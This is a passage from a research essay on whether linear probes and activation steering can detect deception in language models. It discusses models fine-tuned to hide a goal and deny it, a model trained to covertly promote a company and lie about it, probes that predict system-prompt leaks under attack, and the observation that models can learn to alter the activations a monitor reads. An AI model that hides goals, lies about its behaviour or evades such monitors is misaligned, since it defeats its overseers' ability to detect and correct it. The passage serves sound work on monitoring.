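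The best candidate for the shared movement is a mismatch between what the model represents as true and what it writes. *Telling FIBS*, a study by Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, looks for statements that the model has reason to believe are false and explicitly does not aim to detect deceptive intent. Its training examples are mostly statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript. The probes still transferred to false answers that Chinese models gave to politically sensitive questions, where the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest.

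Some cases that matter for safety involve no mismatch of this kind. *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* describes people who told the truth because they expected not to be believed, and reports that brain activity could reveal their intention to deceive. A probe for false statements would miss this deception because the statements were true. Haralambiev (2026) describes another such case, in which a model behaves harmfully but represents its behaviour as right, so there is no conflict to detect.

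### Checks for a claim about intent

A probe should work on domains absent from its training data, and its AUROC should stay well above 50% within each domain as well as across all domains combined. *I've Decided to Leak* reports that linear probes met the first condition. Before the model had written anything, they predicted whether it would reveal its confidential system prompt, with an AUROC above 90% even for new system prompts and new attacks. This is good evidence that the probes can give a useful warning, but they could still be detecting features of the attack rather than the model's intent, because more effective attacks may look different from weaker ones. Models can also learn to change the activations a monitor reads, so developers should repeat these tests after further training.

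*Matched situations with different outcomes.* Words are the simplest thing to match. When *The Illusion of Intent* removed the most telling words from prompts, the AUROC of intent probes fell from 100% to below 10%. The ranking had almost reversed, so the remaining text still affected the scores, but in the wrong direction. The paper proposes using pairs of harmless and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary.

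Hollinsworth and colleagues went further by comparing two models with different fine-tuning that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one was lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet the probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. This is the strongest evidence that a probe can detect more than the visible situation.

The two models in the Qwen result had different weights, so the probe may have been detecting the fine-tuning. This is less likely because the probe had not been trained to tell these two models apart. A further test used a single model, fine-tuned to promote a fictional company to enterprise customers and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. The weights were the same, so fine-tuning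 alone can't explain the difference, but the system prompt might, because it revealed the type of customer.

In another test, the team gave models a hint towards an answer they would not otherwise have given, and resampled the same prompt until some answers followed the hint and others didn't. The small transformer probe separated these answers almost perfectly in all Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. The prompt can't explain this separation because it was the same for both groups, but the probe read the activations after the answer, so this test is again about something the model had already done.

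To test whether a probe detects a plan to deceive before the agent acts on it, researchers need situations that look alike but lead to different rates of deception. They could write pairs of broken-tool tasks that differ in a minor detail, continue each task 100 times from the same step, and look for pairs in which the agent deceives in, for example, 20% of continuations of one task and 70% of the other. A probe that detects plans should score the second task higher before any continuation starts, while a probe that only recognises broken tools would score both about the same.

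Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, but many directions may have the same effect, so causal tests need controls. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful steering identifies a way to control a model but doesn't establish that the model uses the direction to represent the concept being tested. Brain imaging has a similar problem. According to *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, activity in a region shows that someone is lying only if nothing else produces that activity.

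The choice of control matters a great deal. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) explains why a random direction is a weak one. In simplified form,

effect of the target direction = generic effect + specific effect

effect of a competing learned direction = generic effect

A random direction may have neither part, so subtracting its effect can leave both in place. Subtracting the effect of a competing direction isolates the specific part.

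*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found a case where the choice of comparison direction changes the conclusion. In a Qwen model, the direction for the target task had an effect of 0.544 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.175 for a random direction of equal size, but three structured comparison directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. Steering was specific in a Llama model, where the target direction scored 0.824 and no comparison direction exceeded 0.085. It was also specific in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), where the average gain was 0.124 and three kinds of control stayed near zero. Those controls matched the size of the intervention, the extraction procedure or the disturbance to unrelated outputs, but none used a direction for another concept, which is the kind of control that weakened the Gemma result.

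In a small set of deception scenarios, Luikham found that steering against fabrication made 86 to 97% of fabricated answers honest. Steering along random directions did so for only 35%, but a learned direction for an unrelated concept, such as cats or weather, would be a stricter control. The best directions for steering came from the last prompt token, where probes could barely detect spontaneous deception. A direction that changes behaviour well can therefore predict it poorly, so a causal test of a monitor has to use the direction the monitor reads. Researchers could remove that direction from the activations before the model acts, resample the continuations, and measure the change in the rate of deception. They could then compare this change with the one after removing an unrelated learned direction of similar strength.
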